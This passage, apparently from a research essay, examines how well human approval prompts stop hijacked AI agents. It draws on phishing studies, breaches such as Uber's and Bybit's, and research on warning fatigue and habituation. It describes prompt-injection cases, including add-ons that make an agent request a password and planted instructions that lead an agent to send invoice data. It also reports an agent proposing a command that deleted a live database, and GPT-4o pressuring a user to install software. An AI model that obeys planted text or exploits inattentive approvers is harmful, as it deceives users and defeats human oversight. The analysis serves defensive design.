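About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. For an attack on 100 employees, Lain and colleagues expect between eight and 25 reports and, "with high probability", one within five minutes. Based on their figures, the chance of a report that early is between 57% and 93%, and the chance of one within half an hour is at least 94%.

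Of the reports, 68% were correct, or 79% if spam counts as worth reporting. Software sorted most of them, and IT staff handled only about 1.5 a day by hand, even though over 21,000 employees had the reporting button. Over the last five months, the reports led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

This finding applies least well to a lone user. If one employee in ten reports an email, the company can delete it from the other mailboxes, but if one user in ten refuses an agent's request, the agent still acts at once for the nine who approved. Nobody collects the refusals unless the developer builds a way to collect them.

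A developer could add an "I didn't ask for this" button that reports the web page or document the agent had just read. The developer could then block that source for everyone. The block would come too late for the first victims, and reporting private documents would raise confidentiality problems. The button would also work only where many users encounter the same planted text. Personalisation weakens phishing reports in the same way, because the ETH method grouped emails by similarity and a model can write a different email for each person.

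Training may increase reporting of phishing more than it reduces clicking. In a poster presented at CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, employees given interactive training reported phishing 37% more often than untrained ones. The poster calls the effect modest, and a 37% increase adds few reports if few people reported phishing to begin with. But a few extra reports could help an organisation that needs only a handful of early ones.

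### Is an agent's request like a phishing email?

An agent's request should be more dangerous than a phishing email in one respect. The email arrives uninvited from someone the target may not know, while the request comes from a helper the user chose, during a task the user started, when they expect requests. The emails that fooled the most people in San Diego looked like ordinary office business, and the two about hacked or suspended accounts fooled the fewest. Tóth's most successful template, at 36%, was a notice that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a program for tracking work. It went to only two of the 30 groups, and equally routine notices from Zoom and Google Drive fooled almost nobody, so looking routine isn't enough. A message probably works better if it also fits something the person is doing, as an agent's request nearly always does.

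Agent users also have an advantage over people who receive phishing emails, because they know what they asked for and can check the agent's request against it without leaving the screen. An employee who reads that the vacation policy has changed can't tell from the email whether it has. But a user who asked for a summary shouldn't be fooled into approving a password change, no matter how convincing the lure is.

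How much this helps depends on whether people make the comparison. In Yan's and Hossain's experiments, they often didn't, or approved anyway. In the invoice case, an ordinary prompt would show them nothing wrong.

Phishing click rates also make people look harder to fool than they are, because the rates include emails that people never opened. In the university campaigns where the software tracked openings, people opened only 35% of the fake emails, while the click rate over all campaigns was 12.5%. The two figures cover different sets of emails, and software misses some openings, but they suggest that roughly a third of those who opened an email went on to click. An approval prompt stops the work until the person answers, so a third is a better figure than 12.5% to compare with the miss rates in the approval experiments, and it falls well within their range.

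Phishing also usually gives its target a second chance to stop. In the ETH study, after at least a quarter of clicks, the person didn't go on to enter a password or enable the malicious file, whereas approving an agent's action normally completes it. Some attacks on people already work this way, by getting the victim to press a genuine approval button.

Ho and colleagues conclude that organisations would do better to spend on technical defences than on training. One example they give is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct site. It protects even a person who has been completely fooled, because the fake site has the wrong address, however convincing the page looks. The same kind of check would stop an agent from mailing report.csv to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending the raw invoice rows to the auditor, whose address is correct.

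## Attacks that worked because someone pressed approve

Attackers have broken into companies and stolen large sums through approval steps meant to stop them. The best-documented cases are a contractor who accepted a stranger's login at Uber, employees who connected a malicious app to their company's Salesforce account, and executives at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit who approved a transaction that let attackers steal $1.5 billion. None of these people was supervising an AI agent, but like an agent's user, they had to decide whether to allow an action that someone else had proposed.

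Carelessness can explain the approval at Uber, because a perfectly attentive and suspicious person looking at the same screen would have refused. It is a poor explanation for the approval at Bybit, where that person would almost certainly have approved too.

### Danger in plain view

In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), these requests kept the attacker out at first, but eventually the contractor accepted one.

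The Uber contractor saw a request to approve a login that they presumably hadn't started, which was reason enough to refuse. It is less clear what they believed when they approved it. Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* relays the attacker's own story, in which the contractor gave in after about an hour of requests and a message from someone posing as company IT. Uber's account doesn't mention the message, and the attacker may have embellished the story.

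If the contractor believed the message, they did not become suspicious because it gave the strange requests an innocent explanation. If they accepted only to stop the interruptions, they may have been suspicious throughout but still did not refuse. Rachel Tobac, a social engineering expert, told Vice that people may treat such a request as one more "spammy pop-up" and accept it to get rid of it. A clearer screen would have made little difference in either case. Each refusal blocked only one request, and the attacker could send another.

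The contractor approved one login, which the attacker used to reach other employees' accounts and eventually tools including Slack and Google's office software. Uber said the attacker appeared to have downloaded internal messages and some invoice data, but Uber had not found that the attacker accessed customers' accounts. So the contractor could have seen that the request was wrong, but not how much damage would follow from approving it.

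Sometimes the only visible danger in a request is how much access it would grant. In 2026, an attacker got into Vercel, a company that hosts websites, apparently through an AI office tool made by Context.ai. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) quotes Context.ai as saying that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The employee presumably believed, correctly, that the tool was genuine, but somebody later stole the digital key that the approval had created.

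The employee had no reason to be suspicious but misunderstood what the approval did. It gave broad access to whoever held the key, for as long as it stayed valid. Security researchers cited by IT Brief New Zealand warn that such connections often persist long after people set them up, mostly out of sight of the company's security staff. A standing "allow" rule for an agent carries a similar risk. The user may be right to trust the agent when they write the rule, but the rule still applies if an attacker later redirects the agent.

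### A real page with a false name

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a campaign in which callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to connect malicious apps to their companies' accounts on Salesforce, software that stores customer and sales records. Some of the apps were called "My Ticket Portal" to match the caller's story. The employees saw a genuine Salesforce page and believed they were following IT's instructions. By approving the connection, they let outsiders search the company's data and copy it in bulk.

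This case falls between the Uber and Bybit cases. The employees could see that they were connecting an app, but the attacker had chosen its name, so reading it carefully would only have made the caller more convincing. The file name report.csv is equally unhelpful in the invoice example.

The employees didn't understand what the app could do, and the caller had given them a reason not to be suspicious. Their best protection would have been to hang up and call the IT department on its usual number, which would probably have exposed the caller however convincing the page looked. An agent's user has no obvious equivalent, because the agent they would ask to explain the request may itself have been hijacked.

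Google told TechRepublic in June 2025 that the campaign had affected about 20 organisations. Google was hit the same month, though it doesn't say whether an employee had approved an app. The intruders had access for only a short time and took mostly public business names and contact details. At another organisation, they had copied about 10% of the data when defenders noticed and cut them off. Because an organisation can withdraw continuing access partway through a theft, a late refusal still limits the loss, which it can't do once an email has been sent.

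### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit kept a large amount of ether, a cryptocurrency, in a wallet that required three authorised people to approve each transfer. On 21 February 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, but they were signing over control of the wallet. Half an hour later, the finance chief rang Zhou to say that all the ether was gone, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (Oman Observer, 2025), a syndicated New York Times report. The theft was the largest on record in cryptocurrency until October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, according to *One hacked laptop, $6.3 billion gone* (Geo News, 2026).

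Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* reports that Zhou checked the web address of the signing page and the destination of the money before approving the transfer, and that both appeared correct. The page was on the provider's genuine site, but the attackers had tampered with what it displayed. Bybit said in a statement that day (2025) that the attack had "masked the signing interface".

Each signer also had to approve on a hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds the signer's key and has its own screen. Zhou admitted that he "didn't check fully" the details on his. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an analyst who says the signers approved without verifying those details. Whether that was careless depends on what the device could have shown them.

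Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, tried to reconstruct what the signers saw. They conclude that the website showed the intended transfer. A device that could display the details would have shown the real transaction, but mostly as long strings of code that differed only slightly from those of the intended one. The most important difference was a value giving the type of operation. Even a signer who understood this value might have accepted it, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type five weeks earlier. Some devices would have shown even less. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) similarly says that the false website and the limits of the devices kept the signers from seeing what they were signing.

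Rivas and colleagues still fault the signers for trusting the website, and reviewing the raw data could have prevented the theft. But that would have meant decoding the data before every transfer, which is a job for software or a specialist. Paying more attention to the website, the only screen a person could readily understand, would not have helped. The signers did not understand the effect of what they were approving, but the case is poor evidence that they were careless. Zhou admitted skipping a check, though he would probably have learned little from it.

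Requiring three approvals didn't help much either. If each signer independently missed one bad transfer in five, all three would miss the same one only 0.8% of the time. But when they all see the same false display, their mistakes are no longer independent, because whatever convinces one signer will probably convince the others. Extra approvers are more useful against a single dishonest or distracted colleague.

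Displays can mislead an agent's user in the same way. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports research in which some coding agents' approval boxes showed one file while the agent changed another. There was no sign of real attacks.

### Has this happened with an AI agent?

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a person approving a harmful action that an attacker had planted in an agent, though attackers have tried. In February 2026, the security company Trend Micro described malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The add-ons led the agent to tell the user about a fake setup requirement, and a user who went along with it then saw a box asking for their password. Trend Micro gives no count of victims. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. The older GPT-4o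 either installed the software silently or kept asking the user to install it, which would have pressured the user much as Uber's contractor was pressured.

In June 2026, a cryptocurrency owner asked ChatGPT where to exchange one token for another, followed a link in the answer to a fake site, and approved unlimited spending from his wallet. He put his loss at about $2.1 million, according to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026). He believed he was making an ordinary exchange, but the unlimited permission was far more than one exchange needs, which was a visible reason to refuse. ChatGPT supplied the link but didn't propose or carry out the transaction as an agent would.

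The best-documented approval of an agent's harmful action involved no attacker. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, describes it in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and Fortune (2026) also covered it. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website alongside his live one. He had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so it could act without asking him, but it still suggested steps in conversation.

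Grigorev managed his sites with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and records which ones it controls in a file. That file was missing from his new laptop, so the agent started creating duplicates of existing systems. He and the agent began deleting the duplicates, and Grigorev copied the missing file from his old computer. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it into the folder they were working in. The agent then suggested destroying everything with one command instead of deleting items one by one, and he agreed.

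To him, the action looked like a faster way to finish a job already in progress. He believed "everything" meant the duplicates, but he had approved deleting his live site, its database and the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service had kept a copy he didn't know about, and it took a day to make it available to him.

Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he knew exactly what the command did, but he didn't know that the file it relied on had changed. As in the invoice case, the danger came from an earlier step that didn't appear in the request. Grigorev blames himself and says he could have checked. He probably could have, but rereading the command wouldn't have helped, because its wording was the same whichever systems it was about to delete.

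### What made people refuse

Earlier in the same session, Grigorev saw a message from the agent that about a hundred items had to be created in his cloud account, when he expected five or six. He had turned the prompts off, so the agent was already creating them while he puzzled over the number, but he interrupted it in time to clean up.

He caught one bad action and approved a much worse one with the same tool on the same job, so a difference in expertise can't explain it. The number on the screen clashed with what he expected, but the command to destroy everything fitted what he thought they were doing. A count might not have alerted him the second time, because the duplicates were copies of the live systems and he expected a large deletion. He would have needed to see that the list included the live database.

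He had also rejected Claude Code's advice to keep the new website in a separate Terraform project, because he wanted to save money. A separate project would have kept the final command from affecting the live site. He would have made the same choice if he had judged the agent's proposals only by whether they matched his wishes.

Uber's contractor also didn't approve the login requests at first. Uber doesn't say why, but most likely the contractor wasn't trying to log in. If so, they noticed, like Grigorev, that the request didn't match what they were doing, which takes no knowledge of hacking. But a plausible explanation, such as a message from IT, may be enough to get someone to approve the request anyway.

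The contractor may have ignored the requests rather than refused them. Either response to a login request keeps the stranger out. But ignoring an agent's prompt holds up the user's own work, so the user has a stronger reason to answer, and approving is usually the quickest way to get the agent moving again.

### Why incidents can't give a catch rate

The refusals by Grigorev and the contractor are on record only because each of them later approved something that did serious harm. Most successful refusals leave no loss to investigate, and the person who refused may not know they stopped an attack. A collection of incidents will therefore contain almost only failures, however good people are at refusing.

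It is hard to estimate a success rate from a collection of successful attacks. The Salesforce campaign affected about 20 organisations, but the published figures don't include how many the callers tried. Their success rate would be 80% if they tried 25 organisations and 1% if they tried 2,000. The number of victims is also uncertain. Google found that some extortion demands came months after the theft, so some victims may not yet have known about it when Google gave its figure.

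Large losses also get more news coverage. Thieves will go to far more trouble to falsify a display when $1.5 billion is at stake, so falsified displays are probably more common among famous cases than among harmful approvals in general.

Bybit's loss is enough to disprove the idea that three approvals make a transfer safe, and Grigorev's is enough to show that an expert can approve a disastrous command in his own field. To estimate how often people approve such requests, an organisation also has to count the times they refuse. Records of unaccepted logins don't give a reliable count of refusals, because they don't distinguish an employee who turned away an attacker from one who tried to log in and couldn't find their phone.

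## Why repeated warnings go unread and rare threats are missed

Someone who has just approved hundreds of harmless requests is in a poor position to catch a malicious one. Repetition makes people look less closely at a familiar screen, and when threats are rare, people need more evidence before they decide they have found one. Researchers have measured both effects, though mostly with browser warnings, phone apps and pictures rather than with agents. But some people skip a warning because they have concluded, often correctly, that reading it isn't worth their time, and their behavior looks the same as that of people who have stopped noticing the warnings.

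### A list on every app

In 2011, Android phones showed users a list of everything an app would have permission to access, such as the camera or text messages, before installing it. Users could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and interviewed another 25 while they installed apps on their own phones.

Only 17.5% of the survey respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In direct observation, 4 of 24 people looked, which is almost the same share. Another ten knew about the permissions list but skipped it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it, although it was on the page where they pressed the install button. Two of those ten thought the page contained legal terms.

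Most people also misunderstood what the permissions meant. Each respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about them, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Some mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to dial phone numbers under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 30 who thought it let an app make calls.

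Three of the ten people who skipped the permission list volunteered that they used to read it. Around 90% of apps requested at least one permission, so a request gave users almost no indication that an app was unusual. One participant used to worry about apps that requested her location, but gradually stopped because so many did.

Still, five of the 25 could describe in detail a time when they canceled an installation because of the permissions, so the list did work for a minority.

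### Twenty-five million browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested whether people ignore practically every warning, as many security experts then believed. It used data on 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to real users in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the page.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
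|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site is a suspected phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the warnings in five of the six categories, which is evidence against the idea that they ignore all warnings. They also clicked through least often when the warning was most reliable. Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms, but identity warnings often were, because both attackers and badly configured servers trigger them.

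False alarms can't easily explain why Chrome users clicked through identity warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman, but the browsers also differed in which warnings they counted. Firefox remembered sites a user had accepted and didn't warn again, while Chrome warned on every visit. Someone who left one suspect site and clicked through to another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their identity check failed, which removed warnings that people might have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox figure also comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions. The wording and look of the warning probably mattered, but these data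 can't show how much.

A comparison within Chrome gives clearer evidence. Sites prove their identity with a file called a certificate, and Chrome's identity warning explained what had gone wrong. People clicked through 81.8% of the warnings about an unrecognised issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate, so at least some Chrome users were responding to the text. Firefox put these details in a second dialog box, where the type of error made little difference to how often people clicked through.

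Half of those who clicked through the most common error, an unrecognised certificate issuer, did so within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, the loss of care that follows many warnings. The faster clicks could also come from regular visitors who expected the warning. An unrecognised issuer triggers it on every visit, whereas an expired certificate tends to appear on a site that worked the day before.

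Trust in the site also seems to have affected how people responded to warnings. The click-through rate for Chrome's malicious software warning varied between 11% and 25% from week to week. Chrome showed this warning even when a reputable site had loaded an advertisement from a dangerous one, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that people who trusted the site didn't believe the warning. People who trust their agent may likewise not be suspicious of a strange request from it.

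Akhawe and Felt also review evidence that laboratory studies make people look more reckless than they are. In one experiment with 57 participants, 53% clicked through an identity warning at a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own bank details did. The same bias may have lowered the catch rates in the approval experiments, where participants had nothing of their own to lose. But most approval prompts just ask whether to go ahead, while a browser warning tells people that something looks wrong and urges them to leave.

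### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of a new sight and compares later sights with it. If they match, the brain suppresses its response, without the person choosing or noticing this. Habituation differs from tiredness because something new restores the response at once, whereas a tired person responds weakly to everything.

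People quickly get used to repeated warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked how people's attention to repeated warnings changed over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 260 images a day, most of them security warnings, and rated how severe each warning was. Some warnings always looked the same, while others changed. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

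Attention partly recovered between sessions. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer eye fixations on a warning each time it was repeated. A day's break restored about 0.37 of a fixation, roughly half of what they had lost over four showings. The brain scans showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth.

People may have glanced at the warnings less often because they remembered them and needed less time to take them in, rather than because they had become careless. Also, nobody in the scanner had to act on what they saw. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured behaviour.

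For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps every weekday on their own phones, choosing from a store they believed had nothing to do with the researchers. They had been told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on the list. At the start, they rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, students whose permission screen always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose screen kept changing rejected 76%.

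These students knew exactly what to look for, and the forbidden permissions appeared on 37% of the screens. So repetition can lower the catch rate even when bad requests are common and people have clear instructions.

Habituation may not explain the whole drop. The apps were all safe, so the students could also have learned that breaking the rule did no harm. But both groups had the same chance to learn that, so the changing screens are the best explanation for the 21-point difference between them. Either cause could explain the 11-point drop among students who saw changing screens. Vance and colleagues don't report how often the students rejected permitted apps, so it's unclear whether the changing screens helped them tell good apps from bad or just made them more likely to refuse any app.

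Each student saw about 71 permission screens in three weeks, whereas some users of coding agents would face hundreds of prompts in a single session. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Breaks may help these users. They seem to have helped the students, whose odds of rejecting a forbidden app roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, though that estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant.

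Habituation isn't necessarily bad, according to Brock Kirwan, one of the researchers, because the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything (Fox School of Business, 2017). It becomes a problem when one prompt in a long run of similar ones needs a different answer.

### Habituated to a warning they have never seen

People can also respond weakly to a new warning because they have habituated to something that looks like it. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 online workers sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons under time pressure. After each picture, the workers had to click "continue" on a small box that showed their score. For half of them, a security message replaced the score after the first picture. The other half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 score boxes.

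One message asked for access to the person's location and looked very much like the score box. About 25% of people allowed access when the message came first, and about 46% did when it came after 14 score boxes. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, the figure rose from about 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that increase is weaker. Messages about saving a program or opening a risky spreadsheet looked quite different from the score box, and people were no more likely to accept them after 14 score boxes.

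To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People took about as long to dismiss the duck when it appeared fifteenth as when it appeared first, so they hadn't just got tired or started clicking away whatever came up.

However, the messages differed in content as well as appearance. Saving an unknown program may seem more dangerous than sharing a location, and few people accepted the request to save one even when it came first. Perhaps habituation spreads only to requests that seem fairly harmless. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have become more absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

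A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study that again found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. It adds that this may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. If so, training people to recognise a dangerous prompt won't necessarily make them look at it.

Agents create nearly ideal conditions for people to miss a rare threat. A programmer may approve a hundred file edits and then get their first request to send a file outside the company. Because that request appears in the same box with the same buttons, they may treat it as another file edit.

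### When skipping makes sense

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are often being rational, because the advice protects them from rare losses but takes effort every day. He calculated that if American internet users each spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times more than all the money they lost to phishing. He also thought that practically all identity warnings in browsers were false alarms. Akhawe and Felt agree that clicking through such false alarms may be safe and rational.

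The same argument applies to approval prompts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and raises a person's catch rate from 20% to 60%. If one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, the person spends about seven hours reading for each extra attack they stop. At $50 an hour, that is about $350, which is worth spending if the attack would have emptied a bank account. If only one prompt in 100,000 is malicious, stopping each extra attack takes nearly 700 hours, or about $35,000, and many users would be right not to read the prompts properly.

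But the person who saves time by skipping a warning often doesn't bear the loss. When the agent sends out customer records, the harm falls on the customers, and a hurried employee has little reason to consider it. Users also can't know how often attackers target them, and a low rate may rise once attackers learn that nobody reads the warnings. Spending ten seconds on a prompt is worthwhile when the address is obviously wrong, but it might not help at all with the invoice prompt, where the decisive fact isn't on the screen.

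Someone who skips prompts for good reason should pass over routine requests and stop at those that could do real damage. The browser data fit this quite well, since people took the most reliable warnings most seriously. The app store experiment fits it badly, because how often students obeyed their instructions depended on whether the screen kept changing, even though the instructions were the same. People evidently skip prompts both by judgment and out of habit, and an overall approval rate such as Claude Code's 93% can't distinguish between the two.

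### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if every screen is different. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which people searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

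People miss rare targets largely because they become less willing to say that a target is present. Later work by Wolfe's group found that when targets became rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. In signal detection terms, their threshold for saying yes (c) rose, while their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) hardly changed. People who rarely find anything also give up each search sooner.

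That is a reasonable response to the odds if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, but a miss does far more harm at airport security or when an agent tries to wire money abroad.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the tendency to miss rare targets disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Their participants had often seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit and realised a moment too late. Wolfe's group responded by testing harder searches, closer to those at an airport checkpoint, and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. So some misses are mistaken key presses and others are failures to find the target. A chance to undo helps only with mistaken key presses, and people don't get that chance when an agent sends an email the instant they click.

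Wolfe's group found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searches in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. The bursts lowered people's threshold for reporting a target for a while. Planted tests at airports work partly in this way.

In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested for the prevalence effect in email. Their participants handled 300 messages in simulated office work, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate than at the higher rates. Each person in the 1% group saw only three attacks, though, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

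Nobody seems to have measured how the rarity of attacks affects catch rates on approval prompts, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. In Wolfe's experiment, z(catch rate) fell by about 0.95 when the target appeared in one picture in a hundred instead of one in two. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious. If the same shift applied to their volunteers, the catch rate would fall from 76% to about 40% with the linked summary, and from 45% to about 14% with the short description. These figures aren't predictions, because searching for a hammer is very different from judging a tool call. But they suggest that even the best catch rates in the approval experiments could be far higher than people would achieve in ordinary work, where attacks are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred.

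People also miss more rare events when they watch for long periods. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge described comes from Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it took a double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. This decline in vigilance is separate from habituation to a particular screen, and it is more likely to affect people who watch an agent work than people who answer its prompts, because answering at least gives them something to do.

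### What agent users say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners after its interviews, and 107 of them answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle these requests.

| Statement about permission requests | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file they name | 31.8% |
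| I look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

The share who said they read the requests carefully, 47.7%, is probably too high. People tend to overstate how careful they are, and the researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, where people with strong views on agents are more likely to respond. The answers also aren't fully consistent, since 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions.

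One interviewee described losing attention much like the Android users who no longer read the list, saying, "okay, it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Others had decided not to read the requests. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent, which is close to Herley's argument. Another stopped reading anything when a deadline was three hours away. Deadlines don't fit either explanation neatly, since a rushed person may know that the request deserves a look.

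The 76.6% who check risky requests more closely are the best evidence for sensible trust, because habituation alone wouldn't produce that pattern. But selective checking saves less effort than it appears to, because Claude Code's Manual mode already lets the agent read files without a prompt. A user who read every request to write or delete would therefore read most of the remaining prompts.

Selective checking also depends on risky requests looking risky, and an attacker who controls the agent would rather make a request that looks routine. Two-thirds of these practitioners (67.3%) said they were less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. Sending report.csv to the auditor is what the user expects next, deletes nothing and needs no special privileges, so it would get none of the extra scrutiny they describe.

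82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission when the agent was running in an isolated environment. That is reasonable if the isolation is real, because it limits the damage from a bad command. But an isolated agent with permission to send mail can still send the wrong file.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has records of what users did, which are more reliable than what they say. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

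Anthropic concludes that experienced users who stop approving each step aren't necessarily giving up oversight, because they watch for trouble instead. The company argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters. If these users had stopped paying attention, they would presumably interrupt less.

The reasons for the interruptions weaken this argument. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had already got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Suspicion of an attack isn't among the common reasons listed, as we would expect if attacks are rare. A rising interruption rate is therefore evidence that people are steering the work, but weak evidence of whether they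 would catch a malicious action.

Part of the rise may also be the same corrections made in a different way, because users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a step they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users started with manual approval because it was then the default. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than other users to let the agent run from the start.

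Watching an agent work is a better defense against some harms than others. A user can stop an agent that is editing the wrong file and restore the file, but an email has already been sent by the time anyone sees it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents were irreversible. That is reassuring about accidents, but attackers don't pick actions at random, and data theft is usually irreversible.

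The decline of vigilance matters more as agents work for longer. Claude Code's median turn lasted around 45 seconds, which is too short for attention to fade. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, past the point where Mackworth's watchers had begun to miss signals. Most people probably don't watch for that long. In the survey of practitioners, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

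### Fatigue or sensible trust?

Approval rates and reading times can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that people will approve more often and more quickly as they gain experience. The explanations differ on what should make people careful again.

| What to compare | If people have habituated | If they have good reason to trust the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time for routine and risky prompts that look alike | Falls for both | Falls mainly for routine ones |
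| The first prompts after a week's holiday | People read more closely again | No change |
| The same request in an unfamiliar layout | People read more closely | No change |
| Prompts after the agent has made visible mistakes | Little change | People read more closely |

Companies that make agents could run most of these comparisons on their existing logs, if they record how long each prompt stays on the screen. Testing the unfamiliar layout would need a small randomised trial. Shorter reading times alone wouldn't show a problem, because experienced people read faster. The company would also have to plant malicious requests and check whether people catch a smaller share of them as reading times fall.

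The evidence is patchy. Anthropic's paid testers refused the dangerous command less often late in a session, which suggests fatigue or habituation, but nobody tested whether a break would have restored their caution. Dissanayake's programmers fixed no more hidden defects overall after the agent had visibly failed, which is slight evidence against sensible trust as an explanation, though the study was small. Practitioners' own accounts suggest a mixture of causes. Of the survey respondents, 31.8% said they watch less closely once an agent has proved reliable, and about the same share said they had become less careful with permission requests.

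A user who has seen an agent do a hundred jobs properly has good reason to trust that it will rarely make mistakes on that kind of job. But they have learned very little about what it will do after reading a vendor's note that contains an attacker's instructions, because those jobs may not have included such a note.

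## Choosing which actions to put to a person

Every approval prompt takes time, sometimes stops harmless work, and uses up attention that other prompts need. A developer therefore has to decide which actions are worth asking about. Asking pays when

q·r·L > t + (1 − q)·f·B

Here q is the chance that the action is malicious, r the catch rate, L the loss if a malicious action goes ahead, t the cost of the interruption, f the false refusal rate and B the value of a harmless action. The left side is the average loss that a prompt prevents, because it saves L only when the action is malicious and the person refuses it. The right side is what the prompt costs. The person pays for the interruption every time, and loses B whenever they refuse something harmless. (If a refusal only sends the agent round by another route, B is the cost of the detour.)

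The table works this out for two actions. All the values are invented, and the person's time costs $50 an hour.

| | Reading a file | Making a bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is malicious (q) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catch rate (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss (L) | $100 | $5,000 |
| Interruption (t) | 10 seconds, $0.14 | 30 seconds, $0.42 |
| False refusal rate (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Value if harmless (B) | $0.50 | $10 |
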